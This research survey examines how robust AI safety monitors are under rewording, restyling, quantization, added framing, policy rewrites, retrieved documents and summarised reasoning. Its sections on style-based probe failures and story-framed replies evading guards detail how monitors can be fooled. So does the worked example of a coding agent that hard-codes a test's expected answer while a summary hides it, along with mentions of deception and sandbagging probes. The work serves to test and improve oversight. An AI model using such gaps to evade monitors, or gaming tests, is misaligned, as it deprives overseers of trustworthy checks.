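The interception rate barely changed, but the 4-bit guard allowed about nine more violations than the original and interrupted eight fewer harmless tasks. It seems to have shifted slightly towards allowing actions, much as a small offset in a probe's score would do. A version trained to give shorter reasons moved in the same direction, with misses rising from 17.9% to 19.0% and interruptions falling from 18.1% to 14.3%. The differences are small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran the 16-bit guard on a server and the compressed ones on a phone chip with different software, so rounding may not be the only cause.

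Neither guard-model study reports how many verdicts flipped, and two versions of a monitor can have similar totals even when many of their verdicts differ. An operator can count the flips without labels by running the same stored transcripts through both versions. To find out which version is right more often, reviewers then need to label only the transcripts on which the two disagree.

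## Activation probes when text is reworded or restyled

Rewording a text changes its tokens, and so the activations a probe reads. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) shows how closely a probe's verdict follows the tokens. It varied batch size and numerical precision, which change activations by about as much as a rounding error. On prompts, where the tokens are fixed, this flipped fewer than one probe verdict in a thousand. During generation, it sometimes changed which token the model generated, and the probe's verdict changed almost only in those cases.

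A paraphrase replaces many tokens at once, and whether the probe's classification changes depends on what the probe learned. A linear probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. If the deceptive examples are also longer or more formal than the honest ones, the probe's weight vector w will partly encode length or formality, so a paraphrase that changes either can change the probe's score.

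### How a probe comes to rely on style

Suppose two features of the activations each vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the training data, deceptive replies score 2 higher than honest ones on a feature that tracks deception, and 3 higher on a feature that tracks format. The best linear probe weights the features in proportion to these gaps, so w = (2, 3)/√13. If restyling changes the format gap from 3 to g, then

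AUROC = Φ( (4 + 3g) / √26 )

| Format gap in the new text | Probe trained on one style | Probe that ignores format |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 0, both classes in the same format | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| −3, formats swapped | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The probe that relies on format scores better on held-out data from the same source, so ordinary validation would select the wrong probe. Varied training data prevents this reliance if every format appears equally often in both classes. Format then doesn't help to separate the classes, so training pushes its weight towards zero.

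Restyling can also shift all the scores by the same amount, with the same effect at a fixed threshold as an offset from quantization.

### Deception probes in eight styles

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how style affects deception probes on Gemma 3 chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. System prompts told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods. Linear probes trained on the activation at the last token of the reply reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

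Kumar then tested the probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. For the 4B and 27B models, Kumar also trained new probes on the clean data plus four of the styles and kept the other four for testing.

| Training data | Test data | Average AUROC, 4B | Average AUROC, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Clean | All eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
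| Clean and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Clean and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

An average of 0.485 means that the 27B probe ranked honest replies above deceptive ones more often than not in at least one style. The averages don't show whether all eight styles lowered the probe's scores by similar amounts or a few caused most of the drop.

Kumar blames narrow training data rather than the probe's form, because the retrained probes were still linear. If a linear probe couldn't represent the distinction across styles, more varied examples wouldn't have helped. Retraining also eliminated the larger model's disadvantage, so size itself wasn't the obstacle.

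Kumar also restricted the probes to the few directions along which the activations vary most. The AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80 with one direction and above 0.90 in all four models with five. The signal therefore spans several directions, which a linear probe can combine. Training on the extra, more varied data probably shifts the probe's weights towards the directions that remain predictive when the style changes.

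The labels limit how far this result generalizes. By Kumar's estimate, 29–41% of the "deceptive" replies may not have been lies, because the models sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The probes may also partly detect the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model deceives spontaneously.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that remove it

A probe should classify a lie the same way whether it is written plainly or in pirate dialect. A test has to treat edits differently if they change the correct label or remove the evidence for it.

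| Edit | Correct label | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Restyle or paraphrase a reply | Same, if the content survives | Kept |
| Strip markup tags around a reply | Usually the same | Usually kept |
| Replace a reply with a fixed sentence | Uncertain | Mostly removed |
| Replace the harmful part of a request | Changes to harmless | Removed |
| Negate a true statement | Changes to false | Reversed |

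In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, with an accuracy above 98%. They then used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the rewritten requests as harmful.

The Llama-3.1-8B probe had kept its verdicts when the labels changed. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless requests, which should not have affected the verdicts. On the requests adapted from the AdvBench benchmark, the probe's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 96.0%, so at least three-quarters of its verdicts must have flipped, although both versions were harmless.

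This test measures only false alarms, but the probes also missed harmful requests from new sources. A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on one set of forbidden questions caught 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the probes' reliance on phrasing and trigger words. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84–100% accurate on the original data, so a probe could score well there by detecting wording alone. The probes also flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which Duan's probes handled well after training on it.

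Changing a prompt's format can mislead a probe even when changing its vocabulary doesn't. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model takes a prompt for a test. This matters because a model might behave better when it expects to be tested. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, then had another model rewrite the users' messages in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The probe classed 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. It classed about 0% as tests when the rewriting made the messages formal and academic but kept their layout.

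Small formatting leftovers also had a large effect on the probe. Some rewritten prompts contained an "Answer:" field or a filled-in answer. The probe classed 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests when these were present, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them.

Some of these verdicts may not be errors. The rewritten prompt began as a user's question, but the edit removed much of the evidence of that. With four answer options attached, it looks like an exam question, and a human reader might also call it one.

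Replacing a model's reply with a fixed sentence such as "My answer is B" raises the same difficulty. Reviewers may have labelled the reply deceptive because its reasoning described a plan to answer wrongly, and the fixed sentence keeps the answer but removes the plan. If the probe's score then changes, the probe is sensitive to the removed text, which may be what it should detect.

### Why some probes tolerate rewording

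McKenzie and colleagues trained high-stakes probes on synthetic conversations with one tone, length or type of prompt and tested them on the others. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, even when the tone went from polite to angry. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe for detecting correct answers in Qwen2-7B, trained on the original answers, had an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. However, the rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" before the answer.

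Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52–0.59 on 106 reworded ones.

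Some results don't fit Zolfaghari's conclusion that the probes depended on surface wording. Replacing individual words lowered the probes' performance about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The probes also scored 0.91–1.00 on exam questions from a different dataset, whose wording had even less in common with the training questions. Something else about the paraphrase test may have contributed to the drop. The setup also differs from real monitoring, because the probe compares two models instead of judging one model's replies. A control probe almost perfectly distinguished two copies of the model whose training data differed in ways unrelated to honesty.

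The property a probe detects also affects how well it works on new text. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on one kind of conversation, such as medical dialogue, and tested them on other kinds. The table gives the median AUROC on Gemma-3-27B-IT.

| What the probe detects | Synthetic conversations | Real samples |
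|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the user's instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The kinds of text differ in subject and situation as well as style, so this is a harder test than paraphrase. The result still suggests that the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues were a favourable case. A serious situation may show up in similar ways across many kinds of text, whereas a reply can fail to follow instructions in different ways, such as refusing without justification, inventing a detail or contradicting its source.

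### Longer prompts and conversations at Google

A probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt even if the harmful words stay the same. Kramár and colleagues inserted requests for help with cyberattacks into prompts full of computer code that were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over every token will almost certainly miss these requests. If 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is still about −1.

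One alternative is an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token when averaging across the text. The team's design computes this weighted average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so harmless text outside that window can't lower the score.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
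| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts included | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Ten-token windows, short training prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Adding long prompts to the training data worked but made training 22 times as expensive. The window design did nearly as well without training on long prompts. The probe's design was a large part of the problem here, so Kumar's conclusion about style doesn't extend to every change in the text.

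Taking the highest token score makes false alarms more likely on long text, because each extra token is another chance for one. One probe that added up the highest token score from each of twenty scorers caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The window probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become harmful over several messages, even though its training data included such conversations. It missed 9% of short single-prompt attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable probe design and diverse training data.

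### Choosing training data

Developers can act on these results by including every style and format in both classes of the training data. Adding pirate speech only to the deceptive examples would teach the probe to detect that style. After Devbunova retrained the evaluation probe on tests and user messages in both structured and conversational formats, it classed 7.2% of reformatted user messages as tests, down from 94.5%. But the prompts used to train and evaluate it came from the same four collections, so the new probe may partly recognise those collections. Testing on styles kept entirely out of training, as Kumar did, is a stricter check.

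How varied a probe's training data must be depends on the probe's task. Checkervarty recommends listing the kinds of conversation the probe should cover, generating examples of each, and measuring how well a probe trained on one kind works on the rest. Training on one kind was nearly enough for a probe for high-stakes situations. A probe for instruction-following needs examples of every kind, but not many of each. About 11 synthetic examples of one kind produced half of the probe's eventual improvement on that kind.

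Developers can also restrict a probe to selected directions in the model's activations instead of adding data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a language model judged from the examples that most and least activated each direction whether it reflected deception in general. Probes restricted to the highest-rated directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable selection on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on a sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) test.

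A probe that works on Kumar's held-out styles may still fail on other styles. The held-out styles are distinctive voices, like the training styles, so a probe trained on slang could work on sarcasm but fail on a legal contract or a server log.

Probes can lose accuracy even when they are trained on the same kind of text they are tested on. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and other changes, then trained new probes on the altered text. Across ten models, the probes separated true from false less well as the text became less like ordinary writing, including on questions the models answered correctly. Because the probes were trained on altered text, the weakness lay at least partly in how the models represented that text, and adding more training examples may not fix it.

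## Output classifiers and LLM judges when text is reworded

A guard model or LLM judge reads reworded text directly. Its verdict on a reply can also depend on the rest of its prompt, such as the user's request, the written safety policy and any accompanying documents. Researchers have reworded or added to each of these while trying to keep the correct label the same.

### Paraphrased replies

Pinneri and Louizos tested a small and a large version of three guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, then rephrased each answer and filtered out versions whose meaning had changed. A reply counts as flipped if the label changes on even one of its paraphrases.

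The table groups replies by the guard's score for the original, where 0 is unsafe and 1 is safe.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
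| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Fewer than 1% of the replies confidently rated safe changed label after rewording, compared with 36–75% of those confidently rated unsafe. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a guard that is confident a reply is harmful will often pass the same content in other words.

The unsafe groups were probably very small, though. Pinneri and Louizos don't give their sizes, but 35.71% is 5 out of 14, 53.12% is 17 out of 32, and the other percentages also fit a few dozen replies or fewer. If the count was 5 out of 14, the 95% confidence interval would be 16% to 61%. The confidently safe groups were much larger, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies.

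Some of these flips may also be corrections. When a guard scores nearly every reply as safe, some of the few low safety scores will come from odd phrasing. When a paraphrase removes that phrasing, the score recovers. The flip rate counts this as a failure even if the second verdict is right.

The paraphrase filter adds more uncertainty. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Only a quarter of all pairs in that set were close in meaning, so the filter probably let through fewer errors among genuine attempts at paraphrase. But one published example pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a weaker instruction. Llama Guard 3 8B gave the first a safety score of 0.21 and the second 0.90, and some increase seems reasonable.

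A set of hand-written refusals avoids this problem. Llama Guard 3 8B almost always scored these refusals as safe, and every wording had an average safety score of at least 0.959 across prompts. Its failures were rare but extreme. For at least one prompt, its score for "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" differed by 0.988 from its score for a standard refusal.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 replies, half of them harmful, and used a language model to rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. The lists had little effect on the guards, but the stories had a large effect on some of them.

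| Guard | Harmful replies missed, original | Harmful replies missed, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each group has only 50 replies, so WildGuard's increase amounts to just five extra misses. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are less likely to be due to chance. Three guards became more lenient towards stories and one became slightly stricter, so testing one guard does little to predict how another will react.

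### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to give paraphrases similar scores. Their method needs no human labels and has three steps.

1. Generate paraphrases of a reply and filter them for meaning.
2. Score each paraphrase with the guard, which gives p₁, …, pₙ, and combine these scores into one shared target, p̂.
3. Train a small LoRA adapter to bring every score closer to the target by minimising the loss (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

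A guard that gives every text a score of 0.9 has a loss of zero, so much depends on the choice of target.

Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases of a harmful reply safety scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. It is right about the first three. The mean is 0.52, just on the safe side of the threshold, so training the guard towards the mean would turn those three correct verdicts into misses. In the experiments, averaging pushed scores up so much that some guards no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe.

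The alternative is a "skew-aware" target, which depends on whether a few scores lie far from the rest, judged by the quartiles of the scores' log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the outliers are high, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 in this example, and training pulls the two mistaken scores down. If the outliers are low, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile.

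This method still depends on most of the scores being correct. If a guard wrongly rates most versions of a harmful reply as safe, the few correct scores are the low outliers, and training raises them.

On the smaller guards, averaging reduced flips among ambiguous replies to 3%, compared with 32% for the skew-aware target. But averaging lowered accuracy on human-labelled replies from BeaverTails by 1.3% relative to its starting value, while the skew-aware target raised it by 2.4%. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

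Skew-aware training cut the average flip rate from 36% to 15%. But that average gives the three confidence groups equal weight despite their very different sizes, and it can fall without any change in verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which makes a guard's scores less extreme without changing any label at the 0.5 threshold. It reduced the average for ShieldGemma 2B from 35% to 1% by moving replies between groups.

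Splitting the replies at 0.5 makes the results clearer. The table shows each figure before and after skew-aware training. The third column uses four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legalese, melodramatic and pirate.

| Guard | Flips, first labelled unsafe | Flips, first labelled safe | Flips, confidently safe, unseen styles | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 6% → 10% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
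| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 13% → 17% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 19% → 27% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 49% → 30% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 10% → 4% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 12% → 10% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, all six guards changed an initial "unsafe" label less often when the reply was reworded, but five changed an initial "safe" label more often. In styles not seen in training, all six changed confident "unsafe" labels less often, but three changed confident "safe" labels more often.

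Even the improvement on unsafe replies is uncertain, because a guard may label different replies unsafe after training. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the simplest fractions that match the figures are 31 flips among 39 unsafe replies before training and 32 among 87 after it. If those are the real counts, the number of flips didn't fall; the guard labelled more replies unsafe, and the additional ones were more stable.

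Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points, which is better evidence that training helped. ShieldGemma still got more than half of the BeaverTails verdicts wrong, so greater consistency is of little use there.

### Rewording compared with a judge's own noise

LLM judges can give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. If a study compares only one verdict before rewording with one after, some of the apparent sensitivity to wording will be this noise.

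*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan et al., 2026) tested four judges on paraphrases and exact repeats. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict for 72% of paraphrases and 68% of repeats, so paraphrasing did not visibly hurt their performance. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens national security or public safety, they did so for 58% of paraphrases and 83% of repeats. Both comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing, because each benchmark had only about ten items and the scores count ordinary mistakes as well as changed verdicts.

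Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) ran a much larger test in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studying 19 guards that check each of an AI agent's actions before it runs. They kept 1,220 labelled actions fixed and reworded the user's request in six ways in English, for instance by adding typos or making it more casual. A placebo version changed only the spaces in the request.

The placebo changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Real rewordings changed a similar share, 12.4–14.9%, which is not evidence of serious sensitivity to wording. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. Guards built for agents were less stable. ShieldAgent, the worst of them, exceeded its placebo rate by 3.5 points on average and by 5.5 points on human-written rewordings. Translating the request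 had larger effects than rewording it.

This is a mild test, because the guard judges the agent's action and the request is only background. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed its verdict under any rewording of the request, but it also gave the same verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request entirely. Its stability is therefore no evidence of how it would handle a paraphrase of the text it has to judge.

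*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had eleven LLM judges, all now several generations old, choose the safer of two replies from different models. Rewriting all of one model's replies at greater length changed its win rate by less than 2.5 points with every judge. Individual verdicts can still flip without changing the win rate, if the flips cancel out. Some short additions to the replies changed win rates by up to 15 points.

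### Text added around an unedited reply

A paraphrase test always leaves some doubt about whether the meaning survived. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, September 2026) avoided that doubt by keeping 600 replies word for word and adding fixed text before or after them, so the replies' safety labels should not change. Half of the replies were harmful and half were refusals. Five of the nine additions changed only the tone, and the other four framed the reply with a new claim.

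The audit counts only new errors, where the verdict was right for the plain reply and wrong after the addition. To set a noise floor, Zhou and colleagues ran the judges three times on each plain reply and counted how often the verdicts weren't all the same. This slightly overstates the noise in a single before-and-after comparison. When three safe-or-unsafe verdicts aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so a floor of 4.8% means two runs differ about 3.2% of the time.

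| Judge | Noise floor | Highest flip rate, tone only | Highest flip rate, new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 0.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

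The floor for Llama Guard 4 comes from repeats of replies with additions, because its provider's service didn't allow the usual test. An eighth judge, a simple keyword rule included as a baseline, misjudged every refusal after one of the additions.

Only three of the 63 combinations of these seven judges and nine additions had a flip rate above 5%. One involved GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric, and two involved Llama Guard 4. The addition that flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. The flip rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a guard model like Llama Guard 4, never exceeded its noise floor.

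Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict barely reduced the flip rate, which fell from 19.9% to 18.2% for GPT-4o-mini. With the addition that affected Llama Guard 4 most, the verdict flipped in all three runs for 11.9% of replies.

Changing the instructions helped much more. The general rubric already included an instruction to assess content rather than tone. With a shorter rubric, under which the judge decided only whether the reply contained specific and usable harmful content, GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. This change is easy to make, but the audit tested it on just one model and didn't establish which difference between the rubrics lowered the rate.

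Two people checked a sample of the verdicts and confirmed that 90 of 100 flips were errors by the judge. The other ten involved replies that the benchmark had wrongly labelled as refusals.

Zhou and colleagues call the addition with the largest effect overtly adversarial, so that result is a poor guide to harmless variation. The tone-only additions are closer to the differences in writing style between models. Together they flipped 2.1% of verdicts for GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric, 1.7% for Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. Some additions helped, and two of them each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten harmful replies that it had missed.

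### Rewording the policy

An operator may also edit the safety policy that a judge applies, perhaps for clarity or to match a house style. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether such edits change verdicts on records of AI agents' actions. They rewrote a policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving its exceptions into a separate section at the start. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's obligations, scope, exceptions and level of acceptable risk.

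The table shows excess flips, which are the flip rate after a rewrite minus the rate at which verdicts differ between identical runs. A negative number means verdicts flipped less often after the rewrite than between identical runs. The last column comes from a control in which the policy actually became more lenient.

| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Noise between identical runs | Verdicts changed by a more lenient policy |
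|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 points | −0.6 | 2.7 | 6.8% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 5.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 6.3% | 59.0% |

In Weng and colleagues' tests, judges responded more strongly to a real change in policy than to rewording. The lenient policy changed 32–71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, whereas no equivalent rewrite caused more than 10.4 points of excess flips. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to both "with comparable strength".

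The smaller effect still matters because it also occurs outside borderline cases. On records that human annotators had labelled the same way under strict and lenient standards, the four smaller judges had 2.7 to 6.5 points of excess flips. Software also couldn't read Gemini 3 Flash's answer for 153 of 735 equivalent rewrites. The table leaves those out, but in a live system each one would be a missing verdict.

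GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the study, changed its verdicts just as often overall without a rewrite as with one. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its verdict changes occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. Given the equal overall rates, that share is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

Results on one policy may not carry over to another. Of the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips under the main policy but the most under a second one. Operators would therefore need to run this test on their own policy.

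### Adding retrieved documents

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds what it finds to the user's request before the model answers. If the guard receives the expanded request, it has to judge the same question or reply among several paragraphs of unrelated or loosely related text.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models prompted to act as guards, adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. On average, 10.9% of the guards' verdicts flipped, and 72% of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst. 24% of its verdicts flipped, and about 90% of those flips were from correct to wrong.

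When the guards judged replies instead, adding the passages to the request flipped 8.4% of verdicts on average. She and her colleagues labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64% had changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The guards' stability ranking also changed, with the smaller gpt-oss model second most stable on requests but least stable on replies.

The length of the added text doesn't explain most of the effect. Adding one passage flipped 12.4% of the smaller gpt-oss model's verdicts on replies, and adding eight flipped 15.5%. For four of the five guards, random passages flipped somewhat fewer verdicts on replies than relevant ones did, but still flipped many.

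On 1,569 harmless requests that sounded alarming, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The passages seem to push guards towards "safe", so the guards miss more harmful requests and raise fewer false alarms on harmless ones. This shift resembles the offset that quantization can add to a probe's scores. A separate threshold for requests with documents might undo part of the damage, though She and colleagues didn't test one.

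The two remedies tested had limited effects. More reasoning reduced flips in the larger gpt-oss model by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced flips on replies in all five guards. On requests, however, it increased the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five guards.

An operator can avoid this problem by sending the guard only the original request and the reply. That isn't possible if the guard must also check the documents, for example for hidden instructions. These flip rates also include any noise between identical runs. That noise could be substantial for gpt-oss-120b, given how the model reacted to the spaces in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's placebo. The excess of harmful flips is harder to attribute to noise, especially in Llama Guard 4.

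### How brittle the monitors are

A guard can have a low overall flip rate and still have a serious weakness. Suppose a guard flags 100 of 10,000 replies, and rewording flips 40% of those flags but only 0.5% of the other verdicts. Only about 90 verdicts (0.9%) change, yet 40 of the 100 flags depended on the wording. Pinneri and Louizos's results follow this pattern, so an overall rate would obscure most of what they found.

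But this doesn't explain why other studies found so little change, since they measured harmful cases separately. Most judges in the September 2026 audit kept almost all of their correct verdicts on 300 harmful replies. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, the only significant loss of recall from any English rewording was 1.3 points, in gpt-oss-120b.

The choice of monitor accounts for more of the difference. The worst results for paraphrased and restyled replies come from fine-tuned guards with at most 13 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 also reacted strongly to both framing text and retrieved documents. General-purpose models were mostly steadier, but Gemini 3 Flash was sensitive to policy wording and GPT-4o-mini to framing. Guard models are not inherently weak, as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b shows.

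There is therefore strong evidence that some current judges give stable verdicts when the surrounding text changes, but weaker evidence of stability when the harmful reply itself is rewritten. None of these studies gave the same paraphrased replies to both small guards and current frontier judges, with human labels for every version and repeat runs to measure noise. Until one does, the 36–75% flip rates are better treated as a reason to test a particular guard than as an estimate of how often it will fail.

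## Chain-of-thought monitors when reasoning is paraphrased or summarised

Developers reword or shorten a model's reasoning to make it readable for users or keep its details private, among other reasons. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the monitor gives the same verdict on the reworded reasoning, and whether the model still performs as well when working from the reworded version. The second is a way to test whether the exact wording holds information that the model uses but a reader would miss.

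Paraphrasing a trace can affect the monitor and the model differently. The paraphrase might drop an admission of cheating that the model didn't need for its answer, so the monitor misses the cheating while the model performs as well as before. Or the model might do much worse with the paraphrase because it loses information in the original wording that the monitor can't detect, so the monitor passes both versions.

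### What a summary can drop

Companies can give their own monitors the raw reasoning, but their customers often get less. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI provided summaries but no raw reasoning, while Anthropic provided the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the model and settings. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the summaries shown for several Claude models were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, and that one summary covered only the end of the reasoning.

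Suppose a coding agent has to make 40 tests pass, and writes this:

> The export function fails 3 of the 40 tests. Two failures come from a rounding bug, which I can fix. I can't find the cause of the third, so I'll make the function return the value the test expects. All 40 tests pass now. I'll tidy the variable names and finish.

A good paraphrase keeps the admission in the third sentence, perhaps as "The last one has me stumped, so the function will just output the answer that test wants." A summary might read, "The model fixed a rounding bug, dealt with one remaining failure and confirmed that all 40 tests pass." Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits the admission, so a monitor that reads only the summary has no evidence of misbehaviour.

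The agent still cheated, but the summary removed the evidence. A monitor that also reads the code could still find the fixed value.

The risk depends on how often the reasoning mentions the misbehaviour. If a summary kept a random fifth of the sentences, a single incriminating sentence would have a 20% chance of surviving. With three such sentences, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and with ten it is 89%. Real summaries don't select sentences at random. A summariser that focuses on the user's task may drop an aside about a test almost every time, whereas one told to keep anything suspicious may almost always include it.

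Summaries can also cause false alarms. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summaries may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If the agent had considered returning the expected value and then rejected the idea, a summary that left out the rejection would make an honest agent look as if it had cheated.

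Shortening a transcript doesn't always harm monitoring. In tests with simulated sabotage, language-model monitors often did better with part of a transcript than with all of it, and extracting the relevant passages first sometimes helped further. But that extraction was meant to help the monitor, whereas providers write their summaries for users.

### Evidence on the monitor's verdict

No published study seems to have run one monitor on the same traces in raw, paraphrased and provider-summarised form and counted how often its verdict changed. Li and colleagues leave the difference between raw and summarised reasoning to future work. The available evidence comes from experiments that varied something other than the form of the traces.

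*OwlSight* (2026) tests a monitor that receives a description of a factor that may have influenced the model, such as a wish to please the user, and scores whether the reasoning shows that influence. On one set of 266 traces, the monitor scored the factor that applied above an alternative in 94% of pairs, and this figure stayed the same after small changes to the description's wording. Because the reasoning was kept fixed, this is good evidence that the monitor tolerates a reworded description, but not that it tolerates reworded reasoning.

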